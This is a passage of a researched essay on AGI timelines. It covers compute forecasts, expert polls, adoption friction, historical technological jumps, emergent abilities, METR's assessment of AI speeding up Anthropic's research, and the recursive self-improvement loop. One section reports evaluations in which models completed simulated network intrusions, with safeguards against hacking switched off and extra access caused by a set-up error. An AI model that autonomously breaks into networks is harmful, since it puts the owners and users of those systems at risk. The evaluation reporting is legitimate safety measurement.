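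A rough calculation shows how this could take decades. Suppose AGI needs three more abilities, each requiring a thousand times more compute, or nine orders of magnitude in total. If compute grows tenfold a year, that takes nine years. If growth slows after three and a half years to 1.5-fold a year, about as fast as hardware improves, the remaining five and a half orders of magnitude take another 31 years. But if AGI needs only one more ability, it arrives in three years, before growth slows. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the number of missing abilities, and nobody has a good way to count them. Better algorithms could also reduce the compute each one needs.

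Erdil thinks other forecasters underestimate the number because they imagine jobs to be simpler than they are. Booking flights takes up little of a travel agent's working day, so software that books flights doesn't replace the agent. Besiroglu adds that we are impressed by the wrong things. Chess and advanced mathematics are hard for people because evolution had little time or reason to prepare us for them, and they have often been easier for AI than skills that people barely notice. Someone who excels at programming competitions is probably a good engineer too, but this is less reliably true of AI. Many ordinary skills also have little good training data, and somebody would have to collect it from real work.

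Some of this is already out of date. METR's time horizons have grown rapidly since the interview, which is progress on staying coherent over long tasks, though Erdil's objection that METR's tasks are too tidy still applies. Besiroglu said he would change his mind substantially if AI could finish a newly released computer game that it had never read about. The recent ARC-AGI-3 results are a step towards that, although the test's environments are much simpler than a commercial game. Besiroglu said he would also reconsider if OpenAI's revenue reached about $500 billion.

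Erdil and Besiroglu think even fully automated research would not be enough. Besiroglu says that talking about an intelligence explosion is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, law and finance, and the growth of cities. He argues that better reasoning likewise can't speed up the whole economy until supply chains, other industries and demand for new products develop alongside it. Erdil and Besiroglu also think that research is harder to automate than it looks, and that much past progress in AI software came from having more chips for experiments.

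Erdil and Matthew Barnett extend the argument to economic growth in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. According to the forum post *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, one of their reasons is that research and development has contributed only about 20 percent of growth in labour productivity. This is useful evidence about ordinary research budgets, but weaker evidence about a world with millions of AI researchers, because nobody has ever increased research effort that much while the rest of the economy stayed the same.

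Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to remain gradual for as far ahead as they think anyone can usefully predict, but Erdil and Besiroglu are convinced that AI will eventually cause explosive economic growth. They expect this growth to come later and involve the whole economy, rather than start in a few research laboratories. Barnett also wrote in the forum discussion of the article that he expects AI to match or surpass people in virtually every domain in the long run.

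### The panel that expects AGI around 2050

Many forecasters also expect AGI to take decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a poll of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting events. The poll ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026.

The institute set a demanding standard for AGI. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the job's useful non-physical tasks. It may cost no more than five times as much as a person doing the same work. The system is compared with human performance in 2025, so the standard doesn't change as people take up new tasks.

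The median expert gave 2050 as the date for AGI and the median superforecaster gave 2047, both assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. Each group gave that assumption a median probability of 80 percent, and allowing for the other 20 percent makes the forecast later. Treated as one person's forecast, the experts' medians imply a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80 percent) and a 50 percent chance only by the late 2050s. They also imply a 20 percent chance by 2039, so they don't rule out a much earlier date.

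The panelists were predicting when more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be later than when AGI arrives. This kind of question is easy to misreport, and the institute had to correct its earlier *Introducing LEAP* after a mistake about one. But the milestone itself concerns what AI can do and what it costs, not how many companies use it, so slow adoption alone doesn't explain the late dates.

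The panel's short-term forecasts were too cautious. The institute asked about METR's time horizon at 80 percent success instead of the usual 50 percent. The 80 percent horizon was 1.5 hours when the poll opened.

| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 | Median year for reaching eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

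On May 8, before the poll had closed, METR published a time horizon of three hours and six minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. This was nearly all the progress the experts expected by the end of the year, and it already exceeded the public's forecast. Even at the older pace of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would grow from there to eight hours in about ten months, well before 2030.

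Forecasters have also raised their expectations of AI's importance. The institute asked them twice, nine months apart, to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 means the most important technology of a decade and 8 the most important of a century. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. None of this proves that 2050 is too late a forecast for AGI. The panel may have underestimated progress on well-defined software tasks and still be right that the hardest occupations will take decades.

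### Friction or missing ability

Low adoption could mean that organisations are slow, or that the AI isn't yet good enough. Patel argued for the second explanation in December 2025. Companies hire capable people quickly, even though a new employee knows none of the office's unwritten rules and might make expensive mistakes. An AI with the same abilities should be easier to take on, because it could read all the company's documents in minutes. If companies aren't adopting AI that quickly, it probably can't do what a good employee does.

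This is a strong reply to the point about tacit knowledge. New employees lack that knowledge too, but they learn it on the job, which current AI does poorly. More capable AI would also reduce some of the cost of liability, since the insurer would need fewer checks if the AI made fewer mistakes. The reply works less well for reorganisation. Companies can hire a clerk quickly because they already have a clerk's job to fill, with a manager and a set of rules, whereas the largest gains from AI may require a different kind of company. Greater ability also wouldn't remove every legal barrier, since a law that requires a human doctor to sign a prescription would apply even to a perfect AI.

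The evidence supports both explanations. No model met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees, which suggests that the models lack ability, because Epoch is a small organisation that understands AI well and wants to use it. McKinsey found that companies get more from AI when they redesign their work, which suggests friction, because all of them can buy much the same models.

If Patel is right, low adoption is evidence that AGI is further away than the benchmarks suggest, but companies will adopt it quickly once it arrives. If friction is the main cause, adoption is a poor guide to how close AGI is, and people will have time to adjust even after it arrives. Sarma and colleagues describe a third possibility, in which very capable AI learns on the job and solves its own deployment problems. Such AI might help redesign the workplaces that use it, which electric motors couldn't do for factories.

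Others doubt that adoption is slow. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group thinks the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption, not the most cautious. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without involving their hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. These figures are too far apart to measure the same behaviour, and both concern doctors consulting a chatbot, which is very different from letting it treat patients.

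The group also rejects self-driving cars as evidence that progress will take decades. It argues that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so self-driving cars took two decades because those systems learned inefficiently, and future AI could learn faster. That seems right about the amount of practice needed, but a regulator may still want millions of miles of evidence before it trusts a fast learner on public roads.

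AI companies face few of these barriers. They know how to use AI, are lightly regulated and can use a new model in their own research immediately. Delays in hospitals and insurance companies would therefore do little to slow the self-improvement loop, except by reducing the revenue that pays for it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a better technical design can't remove obstacles that lie outside the system. They admit, though, that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

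## How often technology, and AI in particular, has advanced by jumps

If a single breakthrough brings AGI, AI will have jumped many years ahead of its trend. Other technologies have sometimes made such jumps, and AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) is a detailed attempt to find out how often.

### Ten large jumps in 38 trends

The researchers began with inventions that might have caused a jump, such as the cotton gin. They thought of some themselves, searched online for others and offered a bounty for suggestions. For each one they chose a measure, such as how much cotton a person could clean in a day, and compared each new record with what the earlier trend predicted. They called a jump moderate if it equalled 10 to 100 years of earlier progress, and large if it equalled more than 100. They also called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear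 enough for it to stand out.

They examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridges to particle accelerators. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and there were 88 such jumps in all. Most of these came from noisy or patchy records, and only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes all ten, including these six:

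| Event | What changed | Size of jump, in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph cable (1858) | A short message crossed in hours instead of more than a week | 2,085 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship | About 400 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight (1919) | The plane was about four times as fast as the fastest liner | 351 |
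| Nuclear weapons (1945) | Power per weight went from about 2 times that of TNT to about 4,500 times | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile (1957) | A weapon could cross the Atlantic at about 10,000 knots instead of 288 | About 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor (1987) | It lost all electrical resistance at over 90 kelvin instead of about 30 | 140 |

Chemical explosives took roughly a thousand years to double in power twice, from about half the power of TNT to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons added 11 more doublings at once. At the old pace, those would have taken over 5,000 years, or about 7,000 by AI Impacts' calculation. Grace notes that physicists had only recently discovered nuclear fission, that the American project cost about $23 billion in 2018 money, and that a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material. However, AI Impacts found no clear evidence that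 nuclear weapons were a cheaper way to cause an explosion.

Planes produced a jump for a different reason. In 1903, the Wright brothers' plane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, the average speed of record-breaking ocean liners in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But early planes could fly only a few hundred feet, so their growing speed had no effect on the transatlantic record. Once they could fly the necessary 1,600 miles or so, 16 years of steady improvement affected the record all at once.

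Missiles had to produce a jump in the speed of crossing the Atlantic, because a missile that coasts most of the way can't get across unless it travels at about 7,000 knots. Grace thinks anyone following rocket speeds could have predicted the jump.

Many of the other jumps were in qualities that people didn't value much for their own sake. The *Great Eastern* never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years. Germany's Paris Gun of the First World War raised the altitude record from about one mile to 25, but it was built to frighten Parisians and was not very effective as a weapon. Trends in features of a product, such as the size of a ship, had 4.6 jumps each on average, compared with 0.7 for the other trends. Some famous inventions caused no jump in the outcome people cared about. For example, penicillin caused no jump in the trend for syphilis deaths, because an earlier drug worked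 about as well, although it was much more unpleasant to take.

This pattern makes a sudden path to AGI less likely, because many companies are already working directly on AI's ability to do useful work.

Jumps also tend to coincide with changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends sped up or slowed down sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. After the 1987 superconductor, the record temperature rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, up from 0.41. Grace looked at this pattern only briefly, but if it holds for AI, one jump would be a reason to prepare for faster progress afterwards.

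### What the history implies for AI

The average trend had about a 0.1 percent chance of a large, robust jump in any year, or about 1 percent in a decade. This is probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers went looking for jumps, and AI Impacts (2019) describes its cases as likely to be "heavily skewed" towards large ones. A separate forum post, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found a big jump in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author guessed that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, or 8 percent of the technologies, compared with 32 percent of the trends in AI Impacts' own sample.

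Still, Grace came away from the study thinking that jumps were more common than she had believed. Large, robust jumps alone accounted for about 14 percent of the progress in an average trend.

Only two of the 38 trends concerned AI, and neither had a jump of ten years or more. These were the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and image recognition. In image recognition, a neural network called AlexNet won a 2012 contest by a wide margin, which persuaded many researchers to take up neural networks. AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the trend, although that trend was based on just two earlier years of contest results. AI Impacts did not investigate AlphaZero, which some people regard as a jump in the ability of a single system to play several games.

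Measuring jumps in years also sets a very high bar for a fast-moving field. Nuclear weapons multiplied the power of explosives by more than 2,000. If a new model multiplied METR's time horizon by as much, the horizon would rise from 27 hours to about 30 years of full-time work. But because the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, AI would be only 3.3 years ahead of its trend, too little for AI Impacts to call this even a moderate jump. A low base rate for ten-year jumps should therefore not reassure anyone worried about sudden change, because in AI a much smaller jump could be enough.

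The base rate may also differ between young and mature technologies. The first planes to fly more than a few kilometres were far better than anything before them, while each year's new airliners are only slightly better than the previous year's. If AGI needs a new kind of system, it could arrive early in that system's development, when large steps are more common. If neural networks are enough, AGI will come from a technology that already has many users and huge investment. The historical base rate is therefore most useful to people who already doubt that AGI needs a new kind of system.

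### The dispute over emergent abilities

Some of the best-known evidence for jumps within AI came from Jason Wei and colleagues, who in 2022 described "emergent" abilities in language models. Small models did no better at a task than random guessing, but models past a certain size suddenly did much better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and specialised programming as examples of these abilities. Results from smaller models gave no sign of the jumps.

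In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and a model gets credit only if every step is right:

| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of steps right | Chance of getting the whole task right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 14 | 0.08% |
| 80% | 16 | 1% |
| 90% | 18 | 12% |
| 95% | 19 | 36% |
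| 99% | 19.8 | 82% |

On a test with 100 such tasks, the model in the first row would probably score zero, and researchers might conclude that it lacked the ability. The model in the last row would seem to have acquired it suddenly. If the test gave credit for each step, scores would rise steadily from 14 to nearly 20. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the apparent jumps disappeared when they replaced all-or-nothing scores with smoother measures.

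But all-or-nothing scores are sometimes the right ones. A bank transfer that completes only 19 of its 20 steps is useless to the customer, so the rise from 1 to 82 percent would be a real change in how useful the model is. Schaeffer and colleagues cast doubt only on the claim that nobody could have predicted the change. Someone who measured accuracy on each step could have predicted it, provided they knew in advance which steps mattered.

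*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reviews several other explanations that researchers have since proposed. Du and colleagues suggested defining emergent abilities by pretraining error instead of model size, so that an ability is emergent if models with higher error lack it and models with lower error have it. Lu and colleagues attributed the supposed new abilities to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and learning tasks from a few examples in the prompt.

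Some jumps do happen inside the model. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied a public set of small language models with saved copies from many stages of training. For each of five sizes, the set included ten models with different random starting values. In one task, the model had to detect that a sequence of numbers was repeating and give the next number. The probability that the model gave to the correct answer stayed very low and then shot up between one saved copy and the next, although it could have risen gradually.

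The jump came at a different point in each model. Larger models jumped earlier on average, and all ten models in each of the two largest sizes learned the task, while some of the smaller ones never did. Baherwani and colleagues traced the change to attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words influence a model's next prediction. To continue the sequence, a model has to find the previous occurrence of the current number and copy what followed it. When the researchers took the relevant attention patterns from a model that had learned to do this and put them into the last version of it saved before the jump, that version immediately gained most of the ability.

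These sudden changes are compatible with smooth scaling laws because a model learns many skills. If it picks up 1,000 small skills at random times over 50 equal stages of training, it gains about 20 in each stage, give or take four or five. The total rises fairly steadily even though the model learns each skill suddenly. General ability would jump only if a large share of the skills depended on a single one. The experiments can't establish whether any skill is that important, because they used simple tasks and models much smaller than today's leading ones.

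### A few large ideas or many small ones

If most progress in algorithms comes from small improvements, a single idea is unlikely to bring AGI. Grace reached a similar conclusion in 2013 after comparing several decades of progress in chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. According to a passage quoted in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware, and their gains were fairly smooth over time. Genewein and colleagues take the same view of more recent gains.

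For language models, Gundlach and colleagues found nearly the opposite. They compared the transformer with an older design called the LSTM, which reads text in order and carries forward a limited memory of it. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer to reach modest accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach better accuracy. By extending this widening gap to the compute used in 2023, they estimated that switching from the LSTM to the transformer had made training 352 times as efficient. Choosing a better balance between model size and data, as the Chinchilla researchers recommended, multiplied efficiency by another 3.7.

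Together, these two ideas account for a gain of about 1,300-fold. Gundlach and colleagues could explain a total gain of 3,360-fold, so everything else multiplied efficiency by less than three. This is partly because small improvements overlap. The ones they tested would have produced a 21.7-fold gain if their separate effects had multiplied, but the actual gain was 7.9-fold. The 352-fold figure is much less certain than these measurements, because the experiments used models with at most 29 million adjustable numbers, and the largest models of 2023 were thousands of times bigger.

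Whether the transformer was a jump depends on the trend it is compared with. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it was about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM at the amount of compute available in 2017. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that gain equals less than two years of progress. If we count only algorithms and assume they improve threefold a year, it equals about four years. But both rates include the effect of the transformer itself. At small scales, Gundlach and colleagues could find less than a hundredfold improvement from all sources over 11 years, or at most about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, the transformer was worth more than ten years of progress.

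People didn't experience it as a ten-year jump because most of the benefit arrived later, as developers bought more chips. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only as far as the available training compute can support. Any breakthrough would then take effect only as fast as developers bought computers, which would also limit the effect of a sudden burst of ideas from automated researchers.

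Even if nobody had thought of the transformer until 2023, when developers already had the compute to exploit it, the 352-fold improvement would have equalled only about two and a half years of growth in effective compute.

### The hacking results of 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to it because it was so good at hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) checked this by combining about 15 tests into one index. Most of the tests measure how well a model can exploit software weaknesses it already knows about. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. This was a clear jump, but only about one-seventeenth of the ten-year minimum in AI Impacts' study.

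Anthropic had expected other companies to need 6 to 18 months to release something similar to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Within a month, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had done almost as well on a simulated attack. Epoch AI found GPT-5.5 roughly equal to an early version of Mythos Preview but well behind the one that Anthropic's partners received.

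It is less clear that Mythos Preview was a jump in finding new weaknesses. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million of free use, so they were searching much harder than before. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than earlier tools.

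Results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, looked more dramatic. Its simulated attack on a small company network has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It finished 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, finished 16. Complete attacks went from none to three, but the average number of steps rose by only six, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect.

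AISI also tracks how long a cyber task can be before models become unreliable at it. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February, the estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether this was a single break or the start of a faster trend. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks, so the test couldn't measure how far ahead it was.

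AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, with strong security and no deliberate weak point. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to break in, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The head of AISI said the institute had expected the test "to hold for a lot longer".

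The conditions favoured the models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the safeguards against hacking were off and that a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start. Nobody was defending the network. The result was still remarkable, because the models formed and tested their own theories about how to get in and built or repaired tools as they needed them.

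Zero Energy can't show how large the advance was, because its results went from complete failure to complete success, so there is no earlier trend to compare it with. The security company Irregular gave two of the same models a wider range of problems. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on easy problems rose from 14 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 percent for GPT-6 Astra, and on hard problems from 17 to 39 percent. That is a large improvement for one generation of models, but neither model solved any of the most difficult problems.

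### From Olympiad medals to the Riemann hypothesis

Progress in mathematics has been even faster. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that in 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 they could solve barely any high-school competition problems, and in 2025 they reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Early in 2026, they began solving open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, some of which may have been easy but neglected. In October, OpenAI's AI solved the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow in 88 hours.

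On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The next day, the community that maintains the proof-checking language Lean certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Judged only by AI's own record, its progress in mathematics looks very fast but without an obvious jump, since each year's models could do the next harder kind of problem. In *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz describes how OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each. The model solved or made progress on 372 of them, or about 9 percent, so it had not suddenly become able to prove everything.

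The same events look much more like a jump when compared with human mathematicians' progress. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium problems in 2000, and people had solved only one by the autumn of 2026. AI then solved two in about two months, which would have taken about 52 years at the earlier rate of one in 26 years. AI Impacts would probably not call this jump robust, because a single earlier solution is too little to establish a trend. But many people cared about these problems and had worked on them for a long time, which was not true of the altitude record that the Paris Gun broke.

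The difference between the two comparisons has the same cause as the jump in transatlantic speed. For years, AI got better at mathematics without adding to the list of famous solved problems, because the best mathematicians were still far ahead. Once it caught up with them, several years of improvement showed up on that list almost at once. The same could happen in other fields, so even incremental progress in AI could bring sudden changes in science or the economy. People who follow AI's own progress should get some warning, as they did from the Olympiad results in 2025.

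A broader measure of mathematics would show a smaller jump. Patel quotes Toby Ord, who sees "very little evidence" so far that AI can ask powerful questions or discover important new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without these abilities.

### How tests and releases distort the record

Test designers can make progress look smoother than it is. A test that every model fails completely is of little use for comparing them, so researchers prefer tasks that some models can already do. Once the best models get nearly everything right, researchers move on to a harder test. They therefore collect most of their data on abilities already partly developed, and may miss those that appear all at once. Averages can also hide jumps. If a model gains 60 points on one of 15 tests and nothing on the others, its average rises by only four points.

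The timing of releases has the opposite effect. If a company's models improve by two points a month and it releases one every six months, outsiders see a jump of 12 points each time. Release timing partly explains some of the apparent jumps of 2026. For example, anyone who saw only the test results for the two versions of Mythos Preview would have missed the training between them. The later version completed AISI's 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the earlier version, and also completed a second simulation that no earlier model had completed.

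Giving a model more computation for each problem can also produce a jump, even if the model hasn't changed. AISI limits each attempt in its trend data to 2.5 million word fragments so that it can compare old and new models. In its simulated attacks the limit is 100 million, and results were still improving at that limit. A company that suddenly used much more computation on each problem could therefore announce a set of discoveries that an earlier model might have made with the same amount.

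However, gradual progress made in secret is still a jump for people outside the company that made it. If a company keeps a model private for a year while improving it, its staff see each improvement, but a government or a rival that can test only released models may have no time to prepare.

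## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research, and what could limit it

In 2026 Anthropic let outsiders examine some of the progress it usually keeps private. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tries to measure whether AI already speeds up the company's research, as the self-improvement argument predicts.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

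METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from mid-August to late October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test results, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models.

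METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the same data give 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons for that lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

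The graph could also show a jump instead of a faster trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone can be read as a single step up at Mythos Preview with an otherwise unchanged pace. Scores from unreleased models don't fit that reading, and adding the latest ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. A forum user, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one fits quite well.

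METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up and thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. But according to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Researchers described "signs of life" that suggest it could soon.

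Readers can't check the 80 percent figure, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this information could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader who saw all of it might not reach the same conclusion. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

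One reason to take METR's judgment seriously is that, according to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. He also reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### What the companies report

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version of the report, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

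The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2. One of the company's models crosses it when overall progress is twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

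Anthropic and OpenAI published figures in September on how their own researchers use AI. Patel reports that Claude "leads" more than 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who use AI most increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 a day by the end of August. OpenAI's figure measures an input to research, and a researcher can spend seven times as much without making seven times as many discoveries. Anthropic's figure is closer to a measure of work done, but the work Claude leads may be the easiest, which would fit METR's finding about the most important parts of training.

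Anthropic's staff also merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers that coding agents alone have more than doubled the effective output of each researcher there. The inference assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with it.

Survey estimates of how much AI raises productivity vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite technical workers who said AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic staff who said they were about four times as productive with Mythos Preview. They find the size of these figures hard to interpret but think the upward trend is clear.

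### From a doubled pace to superintelligence

Cotra (2026) concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled overall progress, it must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two.

The first is that progress depends on training compute as well as on algorithms. If each normally contributes half, and compute keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms must improve three times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

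Researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter about equally, so the pace of discovery rises with the square root of research labour. To make discoveries two to three times as fast on the same chips, a company would then need four to nine times as much labour.

Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the higher pace, researchers need even more help to keep it up, so Cotra settles on roughly ten times. Anthropic staff informally report about 12. Cotra compares the tenfold figure to a "time warp bubble" in which each researcher gets ten days for every day that passes outside. Ten times as many people would be less useful because they would have to coordinate.

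The result depends heavily on the starting figure. If the pace has risen 1.4-fold, as METR's estimate for all developers suggests, the first two steps imply that algorithms are improving 1.8 times as fast and that labour has risen only about threefold. Cotra works for METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Cotra then asks what happens if the acceleration compounds. A naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. For example, if the past year brought two years' worth of progress at the old pace, and each further two years' worth takes half as long as the one before, the next three batches take six months, three months and six weeks. AI would then make six years' worth of progress in ten and a half months. If the pace instead stayed at twice the old one, the same progress would take three years.

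The data so far don't show which of these two futures to expect. METR measured one change of pace, which doesn't establish that a second will follow, or that it will come sooner. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This supports Cotra's assumption, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

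### AI research as a checkable problem

Patel argues that the acceleration will continue because AI research resembles the mathematics that models now do well. Current models are best at well-defined problems with answers that a computer can check. Such problems are only part of mathematics, since mathematicians mainly want to understand their subject and may value a new concept more than a long list of proofs. AI companies, by contrast, want any method that makes training cheaper or models smarter, whether or not anyone understands why it works.

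Many of those methods combine ideas that already exist. Researchers had identified attention, the transformer's central mechanism, before the transformer appeared in 2017. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks somebody could have invented it two years earlier. Models are trained on the literature of many neighbouring fields and can keep trying combinations without fatigue, so they might find such methods sooner than people do.

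Critics doubt that AI research is so easy to check. In a reply discussed in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Cindy Wu objects that the hard part is choosing what to measure. Researchers have to turn a vague goal, such as general intelligence, into a score that a model can't raise by cheating. Patel answers that several good measures exist, including how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, and how many open mathematical problems it solves. A real advance should show up in several of these at once, as the transformer did. Its inventors built it for translation, but it also turned out to be good at generating text and images.

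This is a good answer for pretraining, where prediction error has been a reliable guide for years. It is less convincing for the messy work where models with excellent scores still disappoint their users. Checking results can also take much more computation than checking proofs. A computer can check most proofs quickly, but finding out whether a new training method works may take thousands of chips for weeks.

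The loop could therefore speed up some abilities much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful elsewhere in the economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the loop to run. AI could become extremely good at making training more efficient while remaining poor at jobs it lacks data for.

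Patel accepts that current models are worse than people at almost everything, and gives the example of a system that can solve Millennium problems but can't edit his videos. But he argues that GPT-6 is better than GPT-3 at almost everything, even though the researchers behind that progress were experts in machine learning, not in those other fields. If automated researchers can make that much progress in one year, he expects narrow ability to lead to general ability.

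### How strong the loop is

Six weeks before METR published its assessment, Naam (2026) reached a much more sceptical conclusion in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. Naam estimates that the self-improvement loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, and expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies but no sudden explosion anytime soon.

The estimate uses the model by Cunningham and colleagues, in which the strength of the loop is the product of three numbers. If this product is above 1, progress accelerates even if the company gets no more staff or chips.

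- **The return to research.** Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, so this is about 1.
- **The effect of better algorithms on capability.** Doubling the efficiency of the algorithms adds about 4.5 points to Epoch AI's capability index. In the units of the model, this is about 6.5.
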